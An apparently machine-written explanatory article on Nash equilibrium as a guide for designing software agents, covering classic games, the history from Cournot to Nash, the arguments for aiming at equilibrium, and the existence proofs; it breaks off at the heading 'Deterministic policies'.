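# Nash equilibrium as a guide for designing agents: what it guarantees and where it falls short

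## Games, strategies and the idea of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The idea belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results also depend on what others choose. It is named after the American mathematician John Nash, who defined it in 1950. Economists have since applied it to auctions and price competition, and biologists have applied it to animal populations. People who build software agents encounter it whenever an agent has to bid, bargain or compete against other agents with their own goals.

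### The parts of a game

A game, in the technical sense, describes who the players are, what each can do, what each knows, and what each gets from every combination of choices. A player may be a person, a firm or a program. Weather, a shuffled deck and anything else that acts without preferences are part of the environment, which the textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* calls "nature".

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. When chance is involved, the player prefers the option with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Payoffs need not represent money or selfish aims. If an agent's goal includes the welfare of its users or its rivals, its payoffs already reflect that. Payoffs also have no common scale across players, because doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding ten to each,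 doesn't change that player's preferences. A payoff of 5 for one player therefore can't be equated with a payoff of 5 for another.

An action is a single move, while a strategy is a full plan of what a player does in every situation it can meet. Suppose a bidding agent sees a rival open either high or low and must then bid or pass. It has two actions but four pure strategies: always bid, always pass, bid only after a high opening, and bid only after a low one. With ten such situations, it would have 1,024 pure strategies. Treating whole strategies as the choices turns a game with many moves into a game where each player moves once. Each player picks a plan at the start, without seeing the others' plans, and the plan specifies how to respond to whatever the player learns during the game.

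A pure strategy involves no randomness, while a mixed strategy selects among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. Each player randomises privately, so one player's draw carries no information about another's.

Let the players be numbered 1 to n, and let player i have a finite set of pure strategies. A combination a = (a₁, …, aₙ) consists of one pure strategy for each player.

- Payoff: uᵢ(a) is the number player i receives when the players use the combination a.
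- Mixed strategy: sᵢ gives each pure strategy aᵢ a probability sᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ 0, and these probabilities add up to 1.
- Expected payoff: uᵢ(s) = Σ s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a), summed over all combinations a.
- Best response: sᵢ is a best response to the others' strategies s₋ᵢ if uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every strategy tᵢ that player i could use instead.
- Nash equilibrium: s is an equilibrium if that inequality holds for every player i at once.
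- Approximate equilibrium: s is an ε-equilibrium if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε for every player i and every tᵢ, so that nobody can gain more than ε by changing alone.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same time. This condition considers only one player changing strategy at a time. A set of strategies can therefore be an equilibrium even if two players could both gain by switching together, or if everyone would prefer another outcome.

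To check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, it is enough to compare each player's payoff with what each of that player's pure strategies would earn against the others' strategies. Mixed strategies need no separate check, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. In an equilibrium, all the pure strategies a player uses with positive probability must earn the same payoff, and no other pure strategy may earn more. Otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability towards the better one.

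### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from an example in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which labels the two actions only with letters. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

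If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 10 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns −1 by defecting and −10 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is also better against any mixture of the two, and the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player −1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 1.

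The prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of its four payoffs, not their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the order as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. A player can see from its own payoffs that defecting is better, without predicting what the other player will do. This makes the game unusually easy to reason about, but two players who both defect each get less than if they had both cooperated. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, came up with the familiar story, in which a prosecutor offers two separated prisoners a deal to confess, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

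The result depends on the list of actions. Suppose each player has a third option, to decline the deal, and both receive 0 if either declines. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because either player can move from −1 to 0 by declining, but both players declining is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a property of the game as modeled, so a model that omits an action available to the real agents can give the wrong equilibrium.

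### Matching pennies

In the second game each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ.

| | Other shows heads | Other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The row player wants a match. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one the losing player would have won by turning its coin over. If the players use pure strategies and take turns switching to the winning choice, they cycle through the cells indefinitely.

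Suppose instead that the column player shows heads with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q > 1/2, heads is strictly better, so the row player always shows heads. The column player's best response is then to always show tails, which means q = 0 and contradicts q > 1/2. The same argument rules out q < 1/2, so q = 1/2. By symmetry, the row player must also show heads half the time, and each player's expected payoff is 0.

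In this equilibrium, the column player randomises evenly, so the row player earns 0 on average whatever it does and has no positive reason to randomise evenly itself. But doing so prevents the column player from exploiting it. If the row player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the column player can always show tails and expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. A 60–40 mixture facing an even one is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.2. With a 51–49 mixture, ε falls to 0.02, which would be small enough for many applications.

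### Conflict, shared interests and binding agreements

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Games whose payoffs always add up to some other constant work the same way, and Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham treat the two kinds as one class in *Game Theory Week 1*. For example, if two sellers divide a fixed pool of 100 customers, subtracting 50 from each seller's count makes the game zero-sum without changing either seller's preferences.

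The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game. Its payoffs add up to 2, 0 or −2 depending on the cell, so the players are rivals in some respects and share an interest in others. Most real interactions are like this. *Multiagent Framework* gives the example of two neighbouring shops that compete for customers but both want a clean street. Whether a game is general-sum or zero-sum matters at nearly every later step of an agent's design, because some of the strongest guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games.

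Both games are also non-cooperative. Nash used the word for games in which each participant acts independently, without coalitions or communication. Current usage emphasizes enforcement: the players cannot bind themselves, so an agreement survives only if each of them wants to keep it when the others do, as Holt and Roth explain. The term does not imply hostility, and under current usage two agents can exchange friendly messages and still be in a non-cooperative game.

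Where some enforcement does exist, the usual remedy is to include it in the game, which changes the payoffs but not the players' self-interest. Suppose a platform fines any agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma above. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 10 minus the fine and cooperating yields 1, so cooperating is better once the fine exceeds 9. With these payoffs, the same threshold applies against a defector, so any fine above 9 makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

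### From von Neumann to Nash

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot reasoned this way in 1838 about firms choosing how much to produce, where each firm's output is its best reply to the others'. He treated this as a method for studying particular markets and never stated it in general. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, thinks Cournot's successors were held back because they lacked the concept of a strategy as a complete plan. It seemed irrational to them for a firm to take its rival's output as fixed when the rival could react. A firm can take its rival's complete plan as fixed, however, because the plan already includes the rival's reactions. This concept appeared only in 1921, in a remark by the mathematician Émile Borel, and John von Neumann treated it fully in 1928.

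Von Neumann had presented his work in Göttingen in December 1926. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, quotes the opening question of von Neumann's paper: how must one of the participants play in order to get the most favourable result? He answered it for finite two-player zero-sum games. His minimax theorem shows that, with mixed strategies, the largest expected payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the smallest expected payoff to which the other player can limit it. This amount is the value of the game. He used coalitions to analyse games with more than two players, as did the book he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

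Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, studied games without coalitions. His two-page paper *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined an equilibrium for any finite number of players and any payoffs, and sketched a proof that every finite game has one. His 1951 article gave a fuller account, with a new proof and a worked three-player poker game. In a two-player zero-sum game, his equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that von Neumann had already identified, and each player's payoff is the same in all of them. Nash noted that in other games, payoffs can differ between equilibria.

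Von Neumann stated his result in terms of what a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and Myerson points out that a theorem in that form could not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Nash's generalisation requires a weaker condition, that each strategy be best against the particular strategies the others are using. This condition does not protect a player if the others do something else.

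### Three uses of the concept

One use of equilibrium is prediction. Myerson argues that if all players are rational and understand their situation, any forecast of their behaviour has to be an equilibrium, since otherwise it would have some player miss a chance to do better. Prediction can also rest on trial and error, with players, or animals in an evolving population, adjusting until no further change helps them. Neither argument makes the forecast reliable. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into steady defection. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds form a different game from a single one, and that people could hardly be expected to reason backwards through all of them. Later laboratory experiments have found some games in which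 behaviour converges quickly to equilibrium and others in which Holt and Roth call equilibrium "a persistently poor predictor".

A second use is choosing rules for others to play under. The clearinghouse that assigns medical graduates to American hospitals asks applicants to rank the posts they want. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson designed its current procedure so that applicants do best to submit their true ranking, and advisers can tell them so. Assuming rational players makes sense here, even though real ones make mistakes, because if rules produce bad results among players who make no errors, the rules are at fault and better-informed players would not fix the problem. Someone who runs a marketplace for software agents has the same task of choosing rules for others.

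The designer of a single agent in that marketplace writes one strategy and has no say over the others. That designer needs the third use, advice to one player, and here the concept gives less than it seems to. An equilibrium advises all players together, and each player's part is good provided the others follow theirs. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, accordingly define the task as earning a high reward against the opponents an agent is likely to meet, and they deny that reaching an equilibrium is a goal in itself. Their example is the world championship of rock-paper-scissors, a close relative of matching pennies whose only equilibrium is to play each throw a third of the time. The 2005 event in Toronto drew 495 entrants, and the winner said that he read his opponents' minds. They admit that the example is partly humorous,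 and they expect two programs that play each other for long enough to drift towards the equilibrium. Matching pennies illustrates the same point. Against an opponent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time, the equilibrium mixture earns the matching player an average of 0 per round, while always showing heads earns 0.4.

Even a correct prediction of equilibrium play may not help the designer choose a strategy. If the opponent in matching pennies is certain to randomise evenly, then heads, tails and every mixture of them have an expected payoff of 0, so the prediction gives no reason to prefer any of them. The reason for choosing the even mixture has to be that the prediction might be wrong.

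## Deciding whether equilibrium is the right target

Nash equilibrium became the standard concept of game theory largely because it covered cases that earlier concepts missed. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994), a seminar from the week of Nash's Nobel prize, recounts some of this history. Von Neumann's theory of two-player zero-sum games had few uses outside the military. For other games, he and Morgenstern proposed "stable sets" of outcomes, which assume that coalitions can make binding agreements. Some games have no stable set, whereas every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Most economists still ignored Nash equilibrium in the 1950s and 1960s. Game theorists turned to it between about 1970 and 1980, partly because Nash had suggested modelling bargaining itself as a series of moves in a larger non-cooperative game.

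Nash equilibrium is convenient because it applies to many games, but that doesn't show that an agent should play an equilibrium strategy. There are three arguments for a claim closer to that one, and each depends on assumptions that a designer can check.

### A recommendation that everyone hears

Nash gave two justifications for equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis, neither of which appears in his other publications. One is based on the properties a "rational" prediction of play should have. The prediction should be unique, the players should be able to work it out and use it, and knowing it should not give any player a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition. A theory that recommended mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would fail it, because if both players believed the theory, both would defect. Eric van Damme calls such a theory "self-destroying".

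This is good advice for someone who publishes rules for many agents, such as a marketplace that issues a bidding guide. If the guide is not an equilibrium, at least one agent will want to break it when it expects the others to follow it. The argument is less useful to the designer of a single agent. It rules out some recommendations, but it doesn't show that anyone has made one or that the other players will follow it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, calls their commitment to doing so "an unreasonably strong assumption".

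A trusted operator can sometimes supply the missing commitment. In an example from Tennenholtz, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half the usual amount. There are two equilibria in pure strategies. In both, the agents use different providers, but they could easily end up on the same one because they may not know which equilibrium to expect. The operator promises agent 1 an extra 10 if both end up on the fast provider, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both end up on the slow one. Agent 1 then does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). The agents choose different providers, so the operator pays nothing. An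 operator can bring about a combination of actions in this way without paying anything exactly when the combination is a Nash equilibrium. The agents must believe that the operator would pay.

### A population that has settled

Nash called his other justification the "mass action" interpretation. He imagined a large population for each position in the game, such as buyers and sellers, with one member of each population drawn at random whenever the game is played. The participants only gather experience of how well each pure strategy does, and they don't need to understand the game.

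If the share of each population using each strategy stays constant, the participants learn from experience what every pure strategy earns against those shares. They then use only the strategies that earn the most, which is the condition for an equilibrium. The shares have the same mathematical form as mixed strategies, but no participant has to randomise. In matching pennies, for example, half of each population could always show heads and the other half tails.

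Jörgen Weibull explained at the same seminar that constant shares don't guarantee an equilibrium if participants only copy strategies already in use. When everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, there is only cooperation to copy, so the population stays there until a defector arrives. A population that has stopped changing is at an equilibrium if participants also move towards better strategies that nobody is using. Weibull shows that a population that copies above-average strategies is also at an equilibrium if its shares stay close to where they were after any small disturbance. The shares in such a population also converge to an equilibrium if every strategy is present at the start and the shares converge at all.

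These results don't show that a population will settle. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes variants of rock-paper-scissors in which the population cycles indefinitely. The three types of male side-blotched lizard displace one another in this way. A population may also leave an equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, but a few B players who sometimes meet each other will earn more than the A players and spread. A later section covers whether particular learning processes settle.

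The mass-action argument implies that the designer of an agent entering a settled market hardly needs to calculate an equilibrium. The designer can measure what the existing participants do and choose a best response. If the market is at an equilibrium, the strategies in use all earn the same and no other strategy earns more. If the designer finds one that does, the market has not settled and the agent can profit by using it. This works best for a small entrant, since an agent deployed in thousands of copies changes the mix of strategies that its designer measured. Nash's calculation also treats the random draws as independent, so it fails if agents in different positions coordinate.

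### Coherence across games

In *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, Brandl and Brandt (2023) propose three axioms that a good theory of play should satisfy. A theory here is any rule that assigns a set of solutions to each finite game, where a solution gives one strategy for each player.

- Consequentialism: only the payoffs matter, not the names of the actions. If two of a player's actions always give everyone the same payoffs, the player can divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else in the solution.
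- Consistency: if the same strategies are a solution to two games with the same actions, they are also a solution when a coin toss decides which game applies and the players must choose before the toss.
- Rationality: if one action is better for a player than each of its other actions, whatever the others do, the player uses it with some positive probability.

Nash equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms and gives at least one solution for every game. This is surprising because none of the axioms involves best responses or expected payoffs, and the rationality axiom is very weak.

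The proof that every solution must be an equilibrium is by contradiction. Suppose a rule allowed a solution in which some player could earn more by switching to another action. By consequentialism, we can add a duplicate of that better action and leave it unused. We then duplicate further actions and average over relabelled versions of the game to build a new game in which all the other actions closely resemble the strategies in the original solution. In this new game, the unused action is better than all the player's alternatives, whatever the others do. The first two axioms carry the solution over to the new game, so the player still never uses that action, which violates the rationality axiom.

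Game theorists have proposed many refinements, stricter concepts that keep only some of the equilibria. By the theorem, every refinement breaks at least one axiom or leaves some game without a solution. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which keeps only equilibria that can survive small chances of mistakes, breaks consistency. Quasi-strict equilibrium, which requires players to use all their best responses, breaks consequentialism because it doesn't let a player leave a duplicate action unused.

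It is not obvious that a designer should accept the axioms. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by switching together. Brandl and Brandt give two games in which each player gets 1 if both choose R and 0 if their choices differ. If both choose L, the row player gets 4 and the column player 0 in one game, and the reverse in the other. Both choosing R is a strong equilibrium of each game, because a joint switch to L would help only one player. But if a fair coin decides which game is played, a joint switch gives each player an expected payoff of 2. Consistency still requires both choosing R to be a solution. A designer whose agents can coordinate therefore has a good reason to reject consistency here.

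The rationality axiom is also questionable when one company runs all the agents. A rule that picks whatever maximises the total payoff satisfies every other requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma, it selects mutual cooperation, which is what the company wants if it cares about the total. The company could get the same result by making the total each agent's payoff, but that would be a different game.

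Real agents will satisfy such axioms only roughly, so Brandl and Brandt prove an approximate version of the theorem for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. For any ε, a rule that treats actions alike whatever their names, and comes close enough to satisfying the axioms, returns only ε-equilibria. This makes the theorem less fragile, but it still concerns a rule for all players at once. It doesn't help a single agent choose between equilibria, because the rule has to return all of them.

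### What rationality alone leaves open

Suppose that nobody has published a recommendation and there is no population to observe. Suppose also that the game and the rationality of every player are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. A rational player maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) showed that these assumptions don't guarantee an equilibrium. Bernheim and Pearce asked which strategies can be ruled out on the basis of rationality alone, and called the remaining ones rationalizable.

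A rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief about what the others will do that includes only strategies they could justify in the same way. In a finite two-player game, one can find these strategies by repeatedly deleting every action that does worse than some other strategy against every one of the opponent's remaining actions, until no more can be deleted.

Suppose two trading agents want to meet at one of three exchanges, but each must choose an exchange without communicating. Exchange C charges the column agent a fee that exceeds any benefit from trading there.

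| | Column at A | Column at B | Column at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row at A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Row at B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, −1 |
| **Row at C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

The column agent always gets −1 at C and never less than 0 elsewhere, so it won't choose C. The row agent knows this and rules out C too, because C would now give it 0, while choosing A or B with equal probability would give it 1 on average. Neither agent can rule out A or B. The row agent can justify A by expecting the column agent to choose A, believing that the column agent expects the row agent to choose A, and so on. The column agent can justify B by the same kind of reasoning. If they act on these beliefs, they go to different places and both get 0. Their choices are rationalizable but not an equilibrium.

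In matching pennies, common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out any strategy, even though the game has only one equilibrium. In both games, nothing ensures that the players' beliefs about each other are correct.

### What players must know about each other

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) identifies what knowledge among players is sufficient for equilibrium. In the simplest case, if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, their choices form an equilibrium. Players rarely know this much, so the main results concern conjectures, the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' actions. On this view, a player's mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do, and nobody needs to randomise.

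Two agents' conjectures about each other's play form a Nash equilibrium if each agent knows both agents' payoffs, knows the other's conjecture, and knows that the other is rational. If the column agent thinks the row agent might go to a particular exchange, going there must be a best response to the row agent's conjecture, because the column agent knows the row agent's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the row agent is rational. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Common knowledge is unnecessary, because neither agent has to know that the other knows any of this.

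The result is about the agents' conjectures, so their actual choices may still fit together badly. Suppose each trading agent thinks the other is equally likely to be at A or B, and both know this. Their conjectures form a mixed equilibrium, but one agent may go to A while the other goes to B.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. They must still know one another's payoffs and know that everyone is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger show why the common prior matters with an example in which two players play matching pennies and a third bets on the result. One bet pays 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, while the other always pays 2. In equilibrium, each coin is equally likely to show heads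 or tails, independently of the other, so the first bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the second. But if the third player thinks the coins match three times out of four, even though each is equally likely to show heads or tails, the first bet is worth 2.25 and becomes the better choice. Without a common prior, the third player can hold this belief even if the game, everyone's rationality and all the conjectures are common knowledge. The belief could be reasonable when the first two players are programs, since they might use the same random seed.

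A player can sometimes know another player's conjecture, although that sounds demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain. A marketplace that publishes its bidding records could put software agents in a similar position. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players may also reach an equilibrium by accident, though a designer shouldn't count on that.

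### Wrong payoffs and missing moves

Equilibrium analysis requires knowing the other players' payoffs, which are easy to get wrong. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) discusses file-sharing networks, where sharing uses bandwidth and risks a lawsuit but brings no files in return. A model with these payoffs predicts that nobody shares. That was true of almost 70 per cent of users on the Gnutella network, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that these hosts may have enjoyed providing everyone else's music, a payoff the model left out.

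A wrong estimate of an opponent's payoffs can damage an agent's own strategy, because a mixed equilibrium strategy has to keep the opponent indifferent. In matching pennies, suppose the column player's designer wrongly believes that the row player earns 3, instead of 1, from a match on heads. If the column player shows heads with probability q, the designer calculates the row player's expected payoff as 4q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal at q = 1/3, so the designer programs the agent to show heads a third of the time. The real row player does best by always showing tails, and the column player then loses an average of 1/3 per round, whereas an even mixture would have lost nothing on average. The agent's records would reveal the error, because the designer's model predicts that the opponent will show heads half the time and that the agent's payoff will average 0, but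 the opponent always shows tails and the agent loses.

Players may also be unaware of some of the available moves. Halpern describes a two-player example from his work with Leandro Rêgo. Player A moves first and can go across or down. If A goes across, B has the same two options. In one equilibrium, A goes across because it expects B to go down. But if A doesn't know that B can go down, it loses that reason for going across, and a rational A goes down immediately.

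Halpern and Rêgo's solution is to describe the game as each player sees it. Suppose that both players actually know all the moves, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has overlooked the option to go down. There are then three descriptions to keep track of:

- The modeler's game includes every move.
- A's version begins with a chance event that determines whether B knows about the move.
- The version held by the unaware B that A imagines omits the move altogether, and this B assumes that A sees the game in the same way.

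A generalized Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy for each version of the game that the player might believe is the true one. Each strategy must be a best response to the strategies the other players use in that version. Halpern and Rêgo call these models games with awareness, and they proved that every such game has a generalized Nash equilibrium. If everyone knows all the moves, the generalized equilibrium reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the example, A goes across if it thinks B is likely to know about the move, and down if p is high enough.

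This helps a designer who suspects that other agents have overlooked something, but it helps less with the designer's own oversights, because nobody can write down a move they haven't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo do let a player include a "virtual" move, which stands for an unknown option and has an estimated payoff. Halpern compares this to a chess program that searches a limited number of moves ahead and then scores the position. The estimate may be poor, but it lets an agent delay or hold something back when it suspects it is missing a move. Once the agent is running, the clearest sign of a missing move is an opponent's action that the agent's model can't represent, so the agent should record such actions rather than force them into the nearest known category.

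### Questions to answer before adopting the concept

A designer can use the following questions to decide whether to aim for an equilibrium.

- Who controls the other agents? If the same organisation controls them all and can make them follow a plan, it should look for the best joint plan. Equilibrium matters once some of them can depart from it for their own benefit.
- Is the game two-player and zero-sum? If so, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, and the designer doesn't need to know what the opponent believes. The model still has to have the right moves and payoffs.
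- Why would the others play their parts? A published rule that they trust would be a good reason, as would a long record of stable behaviour. The fact that they are rational is not enough.
- If there are records of the others' behaviour, does the proposed strategy do well against them? A simple best response may earn more, though it may also be easier to exploit if the others change.
- Which payoffs are guesses? The designer should vary them within a plausible range, recalculate the strategy, and see how much the agent loses when the guess is wrong.
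- What will the agent do if another player makes a move that isn't in the model?

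## Checking that an equilibrium exists

Before looking for an equilibrium, a designer should know that the game has one. Most models do, because every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash published a proof of this in 1950 and a second one in 1951, which he considered a big improvement. The second proof is short and shows which features of a game the result depends on, one of which software agents sometimes lack.

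### Nash's proof

Nash defined a rule for revising combinations of mixed strategies that leaves a combination unchanged if and only if it is an equilibrium. A theorem from topology shows that the rule must leave at least one combination unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

1. Take any combination s. For each player i and each pure strategy a, work out the gain gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)). This is how much more the player would earn by always using a, or zero if it would not earn more.
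2. Add each gain to the probability of its strategy, then divide so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If Gᵢ is the sum of player i's gains, the new probability of a is s′ᵢ(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Gᵢ).
3. Apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It concerns regions that are closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Any continuous map from such a region into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The combinations of mixed strategies form such a region, and s′ varies continuously with s, so some combination is a fixed point.
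4. Show that a fixed point leaves no gain. Player i's payoff is an average of what its pure strategies earn, so at least one strategy that it uses earns no more than the average. That strategy has a gain of zero, and its new probability is sᵢ(a) / (1 + Gᵢ). At a fixed point this has to equal sᵢ(a), which is possible only if Gᵢ = 0. No pure strategy then offers player i a gain, and the same goes for every other player, so s is an equilibrium.

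In the other direction, all the gains are zero at an equilibrium, so the rule changes nothing.

Brouwer's theorem is easy to see in one dimension. The graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] into itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal. The proof for more dimensions is much harder.

Here is one step of the rule in matching pennies, where the row player wants the coins to match. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.7.

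| | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| **Current expected payoff** | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| **Payoff from always heads** | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| **Payoff from always tails** | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Gain from heads** | 0.32 | 0 |
| **Gain from tails** | 0 | 0.28 |
| **New probability of heads** | 0.92 / 1.32 ≈ 0.70 | 0.70 / 1.28 ≈ 0.55 |

Both players shift towards the action that would have given them a higher payoff, which moves the row player further from its equilibrium probability of 0.5. A second step gives probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.38. The players are circling the equilibrium, and close to it each step multiplies their distance from it by about 1.4. Repeating the rule won't bring them to the equilibrium, so the rule helps prove that one exists but isn't a way to compute it.

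The 1950 proof uses best responses directly. Nash said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to this relation, because a best response may change discontinuously. In matching pennies, the row player's best response switches from tails to heads as the column player's probability of heads passes 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 every mixture is a best response. In 1941, Shizuo Kakutani had extended Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point. His theorem requires each set to be non-empty and convex, and the map to have a closed graph, which here means that a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit. Both conditions hold, since a mixture of two best responses is also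 a best response and payoffs vary continuously. Nash credited the mathematician David Gale with suggesting Kakutani's theorem.

The assumptions enter the 1951 proof at different points:

- With finitely many pure strategies, the combinations form a closed and bounded region of ordinary space (step 3).
- Mixing makes that region convex (step 3). The pure strategies alone are isolated points.
- Each player's payoff is an average over its own pure strategies (step 4). This holds if the player can draw a whole plan at random before the game, but it may fail if the player draws each move separately and forgets the earlier ones.
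- Payoffs depend on what the players do and not on how they choose it, so a mixture costs no more than a fixed choice (step 4 again).

### Several equilibria, good or bad

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, and many games have more. Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that the number is finite and odd in all finite games except degenerate ones. Harsanyi gave another proof in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* and showed that the exceptions have measure zero, so a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never degenerate.

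In the previous section's game of fast and slow service providers, an agent gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one when alone, and half as much when both agents use the same provider. Besides the two equilibria in which the agents use different providers, the game has a third, in which each agent picks the fast one with probability 4/5. The fast provider then yields 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 on average, and the slow one yields 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6.

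Nash proved that every finite game whose players have interchangeable positions has an equilibrium, like the third one here, in which those players use the same strategy. His rule treats interchangeable players alike, so it turns symmetric combinations of strategies into symmetric combinations, and Brouwer's theorem applies to these alone. This is useful to someone who deploys many copies of one program, because identical copies can't take different roles unless something distinguishes them. But the symmetric equilibrium may be a poor one. Here the agents choose the same provider 68 per cent of the time, and each gets 3.6, which is less than even the agent on the slow provider gets in the other two equilibria.

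The proof also does not locate the equilibria, because Brouwer's theorem shows only that a fixed point exists. A later section covers how hard equilibria are to compute.

### Infinitely many actions

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because a player who isn't winning can switch to a larger number. Choosing numbers at random doesn't create an equilibrium either. Whatever probabilities the opponent uses, very large numbers must be very unlikely, so a player can name a number high enough to win with a probability as close to 1 as it likes. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to expect a payoff of 1, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to zero. For the same reason, the game has no approximate equilibrium with ε below 1.

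*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) proves that an infinite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of pure strategies is compact (for numbers, closed and bounded) and the payoffs are continuous, so that a tiny change in anyone's action changes the payoffs only slightly. The proof extends Kakutani's theorem to the much larger space of probability distributions over infinitely many actions. It covers that space with finitely many small neighbourhoods, finds an approximate fixed point using Kakutani's original theorem, and takes a limit as the neighbourhoods shrink.

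The game of naming the larger number violates the first condition because the numbers have no upper bound. A game with bounded choices can also lack an equilibrium. Suppose two agents submit bids between 0 and 1, the higher bid wins, and the platform treats a bid of exactly 1 as an error that loses to any other bid. The set of bids is closed and bounded, but the payoffs jump at 1. A bid just below 1 beats almost anything, and the earlier argument again rules out an equilibrium. Jumps like this are common in auctions, where one cent can decide who gets the whole item. Glicksberg's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A game with jumps may still have an equilibrium, but the designer needs a separate argument to show that it does.

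Every real program handles finitely many numbers, so Nash's theorem always applies, but the equilibrium may then depend on the number format. If the players name 64-bit integers, it is an equilibrium for both to name the largest integer that fits. A designer can detect this by solving the game again with a higher limit or a finer grid. If the strategy moves with the limit, it reflects how the designer truncated the game, and the designer can learn little from it about the real interaction.

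### Deterministic policies

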